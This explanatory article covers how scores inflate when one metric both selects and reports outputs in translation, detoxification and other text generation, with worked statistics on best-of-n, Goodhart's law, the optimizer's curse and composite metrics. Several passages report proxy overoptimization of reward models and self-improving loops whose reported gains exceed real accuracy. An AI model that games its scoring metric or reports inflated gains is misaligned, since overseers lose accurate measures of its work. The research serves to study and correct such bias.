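# How scores inflate when one composite metric both selects outputs and reports results

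## What it means to select and report with the same score

Systems that translate, summarise or rewrite text produce more output than people can read, so developers grade it with automatic metrics, which are programs that return a number meant to represent a text's quality. Many developers also use a metric inside the system to choose which of several outputs the user gets. When the same metric both selects outputs and grades them, the published score tends to rise more than the quality does.

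Suppose a team builds a system to translate English into German. For each sentence, the system samples 20 translations, scores each with a weighted mean of two metrics, and keeps the one with the highest score. The team runs the system on 1,000 test sentences and publishes the average score of the translations it kept, which is 85 out of 100. The same model without the sampling step averaged 80. Both averages are calculated correctly, but the translations are very probably not five points better.

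Any metric scores some translations too high and others too low. When a system produces one translation per sentence, these errors largely cancel over 1,000 sentences. A general leniency may remain, but it will often raise both sides of a comparison by about the same amount. When the system instead keeps the highest-scoring of 20 translations, the errors no longer cancel. A translation can win because it is better or because its score is too high, and typically both are partly true. The winners' scores therefore tend to be too high, and a bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same overstated average. If all 20 translations of every sentence were equally good, selection would still raise the average score, and the whole rise would be inflation, which is the part of a gain in the reported score that matches no gain in quality.

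The weighted mean in this example is a composite score, one number made from several metrics. It is the selection score when the system uses it to choose a translation, and the reported score when the team publishes it. The 20 translations are the candidate pool. Sampling n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is called best-of-n. It is usually compared with the greedy baseline, the single output a model produces by taking its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at each step, without using a metric.

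This set-up is realistic. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of this problem in machine translation, also drew pools of 20 candidates and compared the chosen ones with greedy output. Competing teams routinely select outputs too. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry to the yearly evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The system samples candidates in sequence, then reranks them by round-robin voting.

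### The metrics and what they compare

The oldest metrics still in wide use count overlap. BLEU counts word sequences that an output shares with a human reference translation. chrF does the same with short runs of characters. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* that this suits languages whose words take many endings. Both metrics take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

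To build a trained metric, researchers collect human scores for many translations and fit a neural network to predict them. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes COMET as a regression model trained on the human assessments from an earlier WMT round. MetricX and xCOMET are also trained metrics. More recently, developers have prompted a large language model (LLM) for a grade, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces this move from overlap metrics to trained models to prompts. LLM judges now lead in translation. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that every LLM-based evaluator clearly beat chrF, COMET-22 and xCOMET on the WMT26 task of predicting human scores. A more accurate metric still leaves some error for selection to exploit, though less than before.

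Metrics also differ in what they compare the output with. Reference-based metrics need a human translation, and faults in that translation become errors in the score. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems with clean references and again with deliberately damaged ones. The rankings held for five of the seven kinds of damage. When names and other entities were swapped, though, chrF reversed the order of 8 of the 36 system pairs, while the large versions of xCOMET and MetricX reversed 2 or 3. When the references were in the wrong language, chrF barely moved but the trained metrics shifted. Different kinds of metric thus make different mistakes, which is one reason to combine them.

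Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text, without a reference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that fluent output in the wrong language can score well.

A system translating a new text has no reference, so it must select with QE or compare the candidates with one another. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does the latter, keeping the candidate that a metric rates closest, on average, to the others. The developers may then publish a reference-based score, which looks like a different measurement but may be closely related to the one used for selection. The recent versions of MetricX and xCOMET that Kocmi and colleagues used can each run with or without a reference, so a team can select with a metric in one mode and report with the same model in the other.

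Researchers test all of these metrics against human judgement. Under MQM, annotators mark the errors in a translation and grade them by severity, as minor or major in the version *Beyond Prompts* (2026) uses, and a formula turns the marks into an error score. Under ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark errors and also give a score from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) adapts this method to several translations at once.

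Composite scores can multiply their components or average them. In the 2025 shared task on text detoxification, where systems rewrite toxic sentences as neutral ones, the organisers used a joint score J. Lai-Lopez and colleagues explain that J multiplies three numbers for each sentence and then averages the products over the test set. The numbers measure style (whether a classifier rates the rewrite as non-toxic), similarity of meaning, and fluency. The similarity term is itself a composite. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) gives a formula that weights similarity to the toxic input at 0.4 and similarity to a human rewrite at 0.6. The company Cohere used a simpler composite for *North Small Translate* (2026). A GPT-5.6 model graded adequacy (whether the meaning comes across) and fluency separately, and the final score was the mean of the two grades.

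### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He argued in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

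Goodhart's law is hard to apply as a slogan because a measure can fail in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, using G for the goal, here the true quality of a text, and M for the metric that stands in for it.

The opening example shows the regressional variant. In its simplest model, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise. Among texts with very high scores, true quality is therefore above average but predictably lower than the scores suggest. For example, one of 20 translations of nearly equal quality may win because the metric happened to overrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental of the four, since every inexact metric has it and no choice of metric avoids it.

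Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs for which the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Researchers fit trained metrics to ordinary translations, and strong optimisation can produce text unlike any of them. Pombal and colleagues cite a case that fits this pattern, in which models optimised for BLEURT, another trained metric, could produce absurd translations with high scores.

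In the causal variant, the metric and the goal are correlated for some reason other than one causing the other, and acting on the metric breaks the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving text. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run longer. A scoring model that has learned to treat length as a cue will then favour long answers, and selecting with it yields longer answers that are no better. On Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definitions, merely picking long answers from a pool would still be a worse case of the regressional variant. The causal variant begins when developers act on length itself, for example by training a model to write more.

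Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goal. The WMT25 organisers wanted a ranking that tracked quality, and they included an LLM judge called GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank their outputs. Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA directly as a reward model, a model whose scores steer training or selection. The organisers mention no rule against this. A leaderboard gives every entrant a reason to raise the score it ranks by, and the entrants' optimisation then makes the regressional or extremal error worse.

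Manheim and Garrabrant develop this analysis for a single metric and remark that several metrics together follow similar dynamics. A composite score is still an inexact M. It may have smaller errors than its parts, but selecting by it still favors outputs that it scores too high.

### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues give the evaluation problem a formal definition. Most automatic metrics, they write, are functions of an input x, a system's output h(x) and a reference r:

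score = M(x, h(x), r)

Some metrics leave out one of these; QE, for example, has no r. The formula works as a measurement because h(x) came about without any help from M. Metric interference is the case in which a metric has influenced the output:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

Here M′ is the metric that shaped the output, and M is the metric that evaluates it. When the two are the same, the metric becomes, in the paper's phrase, "a function of itself". In the opening example, h(x; M) is whichever of the 20 translations M scores highest, so the published average measures how high M's scores can get within a pool of 20. This is a real property of the system, but it is different from how well the system translates.

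The definition also covers cases where M′ and M are different metrics but spuriously correlated, meaning that they agree more than their shared agreement with human judges would explain. Two metrics with similar training data and architectures may both overrate the same translation, and neither can detect the error. Pombal and colleagues argue that such shared errors are common in machine translation because its metrics have these similarities.

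The detoxification system of Lai-Lopez and colleagues shows how easily a system can select outputs with a metric related to the one that reports its results. The system runs each rewrite through a toxicity classifier and rewrites it again if the predicted probability of toxicity is above 0.5. The style term in the official score, J, comes from a different toxicity classifier. The team did not select with J, but if both classifiers miss the same veiled insults, those rewrites will pass the filter and the official score will count them as non-toxic. J cannot show whether or how often this happened.

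Interference is direct when a metric chooses among outputs at test time, as in best-of-n and MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric has influenced the model's weights, written θ:

score = M(x, h(x; θ(M)), r)

A developer can create indirect interference by keeping only the training examples with the highest QE scores, or by training the model to produce outputs that a metric scores highly. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more, and it did in their comparison of MBR decoding with data filtering. But indirect interference is harder for readers to spot. Developers describing a translation system usually mention that it reranks 20 candidates, but they are less likely to mention which metric they used to filter the training data a year earlier.

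### What selection does achieve

In the simple model of M as quality plus noise, the candidate with the highest score also has the highest expected quality, so a team that wants good output should still select it. Pombal and colleagues cite four studies in which human judges rated the output of metric-guided decoding above alternatives such as greedy decoding.

The simple model's conclusions depend on the kind of error, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows by analysing the same sum under different error distributions. When the errors follow a normal distribution, the law holds only in a very weak form. When extreme errors are much more common, with a power-law tail thicker than that of quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the very top scores. A metric that occasionally gives nonsense a near-perfect score may fall into the second case, and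 a larger pool is more likely to contain such nonsense.

In the usual case, then, the team in the opening example probably does have a better system than before, but it hasn't measured how much better. Its five-point gain mixes real improvement and inflation in unknown proportions, and the team cannot separate them using the same score it used for selection.

A team can make this mistake without trying to game the metric, because the regressional effect appears whenever someone takes the maximum of an imperfect score. The team may not even know that interference has occurred. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do much the same job under different names, and that the two fields studying them are so separate that less than 10% of the papers each cites come from the other. He adds that developers commonly use metrics to generate training data for reward models and pay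 little attention to which metrics they use. A team can therefore download a reward model, tune its system with it, and report results on a well-known metric that helped generate the reward model's training data.

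## How much selection inflates a score

The simple model of a metric as quality plus noise also gives the size of the inflation. Write each candidate's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is the candidate's true quality and E is the metric's error. Assume that Q and E are independent, that both follow a normal distribution, and that E averages zero. Assume also that score and quality share a scale, so that a candidate one point better scores one point higher on average.

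### The basic result

Start with the score. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) has an expected value, e(n), which an integral defines:

e(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the distribution at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one of the n draws lands at x and the other n − 1 fall below it. The integral has no simple solution, but *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to compute it numerically, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to n = 200. e(n) is 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.51 for 100. If the scores in a pool have standard deviation σ_S, the winner's score is on average e(n) × σ_S above the pool's mean.

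Next, find how much of that rise is quality. Because Q and E are independent, their variances add up to the variance of S:

σ_S² = σ_Q² + σ_E²

When a candidate scores x points above the mean, Q and E share the credit in proportion to their variances, so its expected quality is x × σ_Q²/σ_S² above the mean. That fraction is ρ², the square of the correlation between S and Q. It applies to the winner as it does to any other candidate with the same score. Therefore:

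- rise in score = e(n) × σ_S
- rise in quality = ρ² × e(n) × σ_S
- inflation = (1 − ρ²) × e(n) × σ_S

Animal breeders have used the same relation for decades to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive it for AI systems that try several changes to themselves and keep the best one.

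Now let both standard deviations equal 1. Then σ_S is √2, or 1.41, and ρ² is one half. With 20 candidates, the score rises by 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 and quality rises by 1.32. With 100 candidates, the score rises by 3.55 and quality by 1.77. The gap between score and quality widens from 1.32 to 1.77 with the larger pool, even though half of the gain is real in both cases.

| Candidates (n) | e(n) | Rise in selection score | Rise in quality | Rise in a held-out metric whose errors correlate 0.5 |
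|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.66 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 2.91 |

Larger pools bring diminishing returns. Going from 20 candidates to 100 takes five times as much sampling and adds 0.45 to quality. For very large n, e(n) approaches √(2 ln n), an upper bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. At n = 20 the bound is 2.45, well above the true 1.87, so the listed values are better for pools of ordinary size.

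If the correlation between score and quality were 0.5, only a quarter of the gain in score from selection would be a real gain in quality. Anything that reduces σ_E, such as averaging several metrics that make different mistakes, increases that fraction.

These gains are relative to the average candidate, but developers usually compare with greedy output, which is often better than a typical sample. Suppose greedy output is 0.5 better and the metric has no special bias towards it. Best-of-20 then shows a gain of 2.14 over greedy output, of which 0.82 is real. The inflation is still 1.32, but it is now 62% of the reported gain instead of half.

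### Which correlation counts

The correlation in these formulas is calculated across candidates for the same input. A metric may correlate with human scores mainly because both are low for every translation of a hard sentence, and that correlation doesn't help choose among translations of the same sentence.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 graded four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across the whole data set, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt.

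The model predicts that a perfect judge would gain e(n) × σ_Q in quality and that an imperfect one would gain ρ times as much, whatever scale it grades on. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 should therefore capture 27% of the possible gain. Landesberg's judge captured 21%, which is fairly close given that its grades were far from normally distributed. It used only about 20 different values and gave two-thirds of the pairs a tie. When the same judge compared two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs that included some deliberately easy ones, the captured share rose from 21% to 61%.

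### Checking with a second metric

Suppose the team now checks its best-of-20 output with a held-out metric, one not used in the selection. Its errors are as large as the selection score's, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. The winners' selection scores contain 1.32 points of error on average, and half of that, 0.66, carries over to the new metric. The new metric therefore shows the real gain of 1.32 plus 0.66 of error, a total of 1.98, which is 50% more than the real gain.

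The held-out metric has removed half of the inflation, but readers cannot detect the other half from its scores alone. It would show the correct figure of 1.32 if the errors were uncorrelated, and 2.64, with none of the inflation removed, if they were perfectly correlated. A held-out metric's reliability therefore depends on how much error it shares with the selection score, which researchers have measured for real translation metrics.

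### Chance error and stable bias

Some errors vary between evaluations. An LLM judge may give a translation 78 on one run and 84 on the next, and a system may do well on a test set that happens to contain easy sentences. Other errors recur, so a metric that overrates long or very literal translations will overrate the same ones each time it scores them.

Scoring the winner again removes only the part of the inflation that comes from chance. In the example with 20 candidates, suppose that chance and stable bias each make up half of the error variance. The winner's rise of 2.64 points then consists of 1.32 from quality, 0.66 from stable bias and 0.66 from chance, so a fresh score gives a rise of 1.98. This matches the rise on the held-out metric, because a second run of the judge is equivalent to another metric whose errors correlate 0.5 with those of the first.

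Trained metrics such as COMET give the same text the same score every time, so running them again removes none of their error. When a team uses such a metric to select an output, rescoring that output with it repeats the same error, so the team has to check the score with other metrics or human raters.

Different metrics can also share chance error if a team computes them on the same sample. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 randomised experiments on the customers of an online business. It used a quick metric to choose which change to adopt and a slower one, such as the customers' long-term value, to measure the payoff. Under the standard way of choosing the quick metric, the average reward was 0.249 when the two metrics came from different customers, but it appeared to be 0.562 when they came from the same customers. The second figure was higher because an unusually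 good group of customers had raised both metrics.

### Choosing among system variants

Developers also try several prompts, models or settings on one test set and keep the variant with the best average score. The same arithmetic applies, with variants in place of candidates, but chance plays a larger part.

Suppose a team compares ten equally good variants on 400 sentences, and each variant's score on a sentence varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of a variant's average score is then 10/√400 = 0.5 points. The highest of ten such averages is typically 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen variant appears 1.54 × 0.5 = 0.77 points better than average. On 100 sentences, this illusory gain doubles to 1.54 points. A larger test set therefore reduces the inflation, unlike in best-of-n. Only differences between the variants count, because a hard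 sentence that lowers every variant's score equally does not affect the choice.

Hu and Tang tested the effect on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. This ran for up to 20 rounds on the same selection set. The researchers held back 600 other items to measure real accuracy. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' questions, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, but real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it had started.

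Hu and Tang also checked the formula by picking the best rewrite in each round on part of their data and measuring its advantage on the rest. The normal model predicted the real share of the advantage with an average error of 0.064, on a scale from 0 to 1. It overestimated that share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such effects do not follow a normal distribution. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the error to 0.034.

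Selection can inflate a score even when a team tries only one variant. Suppose the variant's true performance is one standard error of the test below the current system's, and the team keeps it only if it scores better. When the team keeps the variant, the test will overstate its performance relative to the current system by 1.53 standard errors on average.

A fresh test set corrects, on average, for the inflation due to chance. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the fresh set has to be large enough for the difference a team wants to detect.

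Evaluating on separate data does not remove a stable bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts use data from a randomised trial, with separate samples for choosing a treatment and evaluating it. Their model is accurate on average but wrong in a region with little data, and optimisation leads to that region. The chosen treatment looks nearly as good as the best possible one but has no effect. Similarly, a translation metric that overrates one variant's style will do so on every new test set.

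When a team uses the same metric to select outputs and then to pick its best variant, both selections inflate that variant's score.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper considers a decision maker who estimates the value of several options, picks the one with the highest estimate, and later finds out what it was worth. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. With equally good options and independent normal errors, the expected shortfall is again e(n) standard deviations of the estimates, which is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten.

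The proof is short and needs no normal distribution, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one that is truly best. Then

S_w − Q_w ≥ S_w − Q_b ≥ S_b − Q_b

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as w, and the right one because w scores at least as high as b. The last term is the error on b, the truly best candidate. If the metric is unbiased, that error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. The errors may have any distribution and need not be independent.

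The curse is smaller when the options share some of their error, and it disappears if every option has exactly the same error. Real differences between the options also reduce it, since the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time in this case, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 and corrected the figure in 2007.

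Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation. In the model above, this means multiplying the winner's lead over the pool's mean by ρ², so a lead of 2.64 becomes 1.32, which is correct on average. The adjustment changes the reported score, but it can change which candidate is chosen only if the metric is noisier for some candidates than for others. Ben-Haim notes that the distributions are difficult to know. A team can work out ρ² only if it has some other evidence of quality, typically human judgements of several candidates for the same input.

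### When quality stops rising

The optimizer's curse is general. The model also predicts that more selection always improves quality, but this prediction assumes normal, independent errors. In experiments, more selection sometimes lowers quality.

The best-known example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a large "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn higher scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold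 score rose at first and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n they calculated it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2 for a pool of 20 and 10 for a pool of 60,000. With d as the square root of KL, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
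- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For large pools both d and e(n) grow like √(ln n), so the term αd corresponds to the steady rise in the normal model. The normal model has no equivalent of the term βd², which is small at first but makes the curve peak at d = α/(2β) and then decline. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the curve declined.

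Gao and colleagues showed that independent, normally distributed noise could not produce the decline. They attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Later work has clarified how the limit depends on the training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and pools of up to 8,192. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M curve fit almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory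 also implies that once KL reaches roughly log M, the training data cannot support further gains and more selection only adds risk.

### Heavy tails and uneven errors

Very large errors can defeat selection even if they are rare. Suppose one candidate in 200 gets an absurdly high score regardless of its quality, and the sizes of these errors vary widely. The other candidates follow the normal model with both standard deviations equal to 1. A pool of 20 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one such error, in which case the winner is of only average quality. These errors reduce the expected gain in quality from 1.32 to 1.19. With 100 candidates, the chance is 39% and the expected gain is 1.07, less than with 20. With 1,000, the chance is more than 99% and the expected gain is close to zero, even though the published score is higher than with the smaller pools.

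Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for error that is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. An extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the threshold rises.

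Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution, though one test, on random token strings, was ambiguous. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that error and quality were not independent.

In a small example from their paper, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The metric scores very good and very bad outputs without error, but makes normally distributed errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and none of its errors has a heavy tail. Yet the errors on middling outputs are large enough that these outputs make up most of the very highest scores, so as selection becomes more extreme, the quality of the selected outputs falls back to average.

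*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same pattern for tasks with right and wrong answers. The outcome depends on whether correct or wrong answers are more common among the top scores. Suppose half of the answers are correct. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Taking the higher-scoring of two answers raises the chance of a correct one from 50% to 59%. But among answers that score above 4, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1, and the top-scoring answer in a large enough pool will nearly always be wrong. A translation metric could behave like this if it scored good translations consistently and bad ones erratically.

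*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the original model already produces. A flaw that appears in one output per million will seldom turn up in a pool of 20, however highly the metric scores it. Training on the score doesn't have this limit, because it can make a rare output common.

For moderate pools, then, the normal model predicts inflation more reliably than it predicts steady improvement in quality. A team can test the prediction of improvement by having people judge candidates from different ranks in its pools. If quality levels off or drops near the top, a smaller pool is better. *Whether or Where?* (2026) turns this idea into a rule for limiting n, based on a set of candidates with known quality. *Tail Competition* offers a warning sign that needs only the scores, but it is designed for cases where correct and incorrect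 answers form separate clusters of scores. Translations range gradually from poor to excellent, so their scores may not form such clusters.

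## Combining several metrics into one score

Developers combine metrics for two reasons. A single metric may cover only part of what makes a text good. A toxicity classifier, for example, does not measure whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. An average of several metrics may also have smaller errors than any one of them. How well a composite serves either purpose depends on the rule for combining the scores, how much each component varies, and what errors the components share.

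### Choosing a rule

Suppose a system rewrites rude sentences politely and has two candidates for one sentence. Candidate A scores 1.0 on style, 0.3 on meaning and 0.9 on fluency. It is polite and reads well, but it has lost most of what the sentence meant. Candidate B scores 0.65, 0.7 and 0.7. The common rules disagree about which is better:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean (weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.68 | A |
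| Geometric mean (equal weights) | 0.65 | 0.68 | B |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.32 | B |
| Average of ranks (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
| Gate (meaning at least 0.5), then weighted mean | rejected | 0.68 | B |

The weighted mean is the easiest rule to explain because its weights set how much of a gain in one component makes up for a loss in another. Here a loss of 0.1 in meaning lowers the score as much as a loss of 0.1 in style or 0.2 in fluency, however low the meaning score already is. This makes sense when the components can stand in for one another, such as several metrics of the same quality, but less sense when each component is a requirement.

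A product responds to percentage changes. Doubling the meaning score from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the product, and a zero on any component makes the whole score zero. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so the two rules rank the candidates for a sentence in the same order, though they can rank systems differently when averaged over a test set. Under either rule, if a classifier wrongly gives a good rewrite a style score near zero, the combined score will be low even if the other scores are high.

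To average ranks, a developer orders the candidates on each component and averages their positions. The components then need no common scale, and an extremely high score counts only as a first place. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. A wins because it comes first on two of the three components, although it trails by 0.4 on meaning and leads by only 0.2 on fluency. The result also depends on the other candidates in the pool. Suppose the system adds two candidates with scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, 0.4, 0.5. Both are worse than B on every component, but they push A down to fourth place on meaning. A's average rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B wins.

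A hard gate rejects any candidate that fails a test and ranks the rest by some other rule. This makes a requirement explicit, but a gate set at 0.5 rejects a score of 0.49 and accepts 0.51, even though the metric's error may be much larger than that difference. The system also needs a fallback for when every candidate fails. A gate is still subject to selection effects, because the poor candidates that pass are mostly those whose scores were too high.

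### How a mean can hide a failure

Candidate A's win under the weighted mean is an example of a general result. For any weighted mean of two or more scores between 0 and 1, with positive weights that add up to 1, it is always possible to find two systems where the one with the higher mean is worse on the component that matters most. Lonkar (2026) proves this in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* for software that extracts facts from invoices and bank statements, but the argument does not depend on that application.

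The proof constructs such a pair. Let w be the weight of the critical component.

- System A scores 0 on the critical component and 1 on all the others, so its mean is 1 − w.
- System B scores b on every component, so its mean is b.
- Choose any b between 0 and 1 − w. A then has the higher mean, but B is better on the critical component.

If meaning has a weight of 0.4, a system that loses the meaning entirely can still reach 0.60 by scoring perfectly on the other metrics, and so beat a system that scores 0.59 on every metric. A larger weight on meaning lowers the score that the second system needs to avoid this, but any weight below 1 still allows it to happen.

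The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. Selection makes them more likely, because best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest mean in the pool, regardless of how it reached that mean.

Lonkar still uses a composite to rank systems, but only those that pass separate gates. A system passes if its composite S reaches a minimum τ and if, for every critical kind of error g, the error rate stays under a limit η:

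S ≥ τ and U_g ≤ η_g for every g

U_g is an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which makes it a stricter measure than the observed rate. A small test with no errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a team needs about 2,995 independent cases with no errors. A translation team could set such gates for wrong numbers or dropped negations.

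### Spread acts as a hidden weight

In a weighted mean, a component that hardly varies has little effect on which candidate wins, whatever its nominal weight. Suppose that among the candidates for one sentence, the standard deviation is 0.12 for style scores and 0.04 for meaning scores, and that the two vary independently. With equal weights, style accounts for 0.0144/(0.0144 + 0.0016), or 90%, of the variance of the composite. Under the normal model, selecting the best of 20 candidates raises style by 1.77 of its own standard deviations and meaning by 0.59. Meaning would need three times the weight of style to have equal influence.

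The imbalance is worse when the components are negatively correlated. If style and meaning have a correlation of −0.5 across candidates, best-of-20 with equal weights raises the composite by 0.099 while the meaning score falls by 0.014. A developer who looks only at the composite would see steady improvement and miss this decline. In this example, the meaning score falls whenever the correlation is below −1/3.

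Human scores have the same property. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, studied the MQM scores that WMT uses to judge translation metrics. The total error score is close to the sum of adequacy errors and fluency errors, and the ranking of systems follows whichever varies more from system to system. They describe the balance with

β = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_f²)

where σ_a and σ_f are the standard deviations of the two error scores across systems. They prove that β also gives adequacy's share of the average squared gap between pairs of systems, which is why it affects rankings. It depends on who takes part. If a few systems with clumsy output join the comparison, fluency gains influence although nobody has changed the formula, and metrics that are sensitive to fluency start to look better.

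The usual remedy is to standardise each component by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Each component's influence on the composite then matches its nominal weight, apart from the effect of any correlation between components. If developers calculate the mean and standard deviation separately for each pool of candidates, the difference between fluency scores of 0.97 and 0.99 can count as much as the difference between meaning scores of 0.3 and 0.9, and noise may decide which candidate is selected. Fixed values from a development set avoid this and keep scores comparable between systems. Developers can instead rescale each component so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, but then two extreme candidates set the scale.

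Products and geometric means have a different weakness, in that adding a constant to one component can reorder the candidates, even though multiplying it by a constant does not. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, gives the example of a style score that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 on one dataset and from 0.8 to 0.9 on another. The best system beats the worst by 50% on the first dataset and by 12.5% on the second, so style affects the geometric mean much more on the first. Pang suggests subtracting a learned threshold from each component before multiplying.

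### Is a composite harder to inflate?

Take K metrics of the same quality, each with error variance σ_E², and let the errors of any two have correlation r. The error variance of their average is

σ_E² × [r + (1 − r)/K]

If K metrics have equal error variance and every pair of errors has correlation r, averaging the metrics leaves a fraction r + (1 − r)/K of that variance. This comes from adding the K variances and K(K − 1) covariances and dividing by K². Only the second term shrinks as metrics are added. With r = 0.6, averaging five metrics leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 68% of the original error variance, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave 60%.

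The effect on inflation follows from the model with 20 candidates in which quality and error both start with a standard deviation of 1:

| Selection score | Error variance | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Five metrics, r = 0.9 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Five metrics, r = 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.42 | 1.44 | 0.98 |
| Five metrics, r = 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 0.68 |
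| Five metrics, r = 0 | 0.20 | 2.05 | 1.70 | 0.34 |

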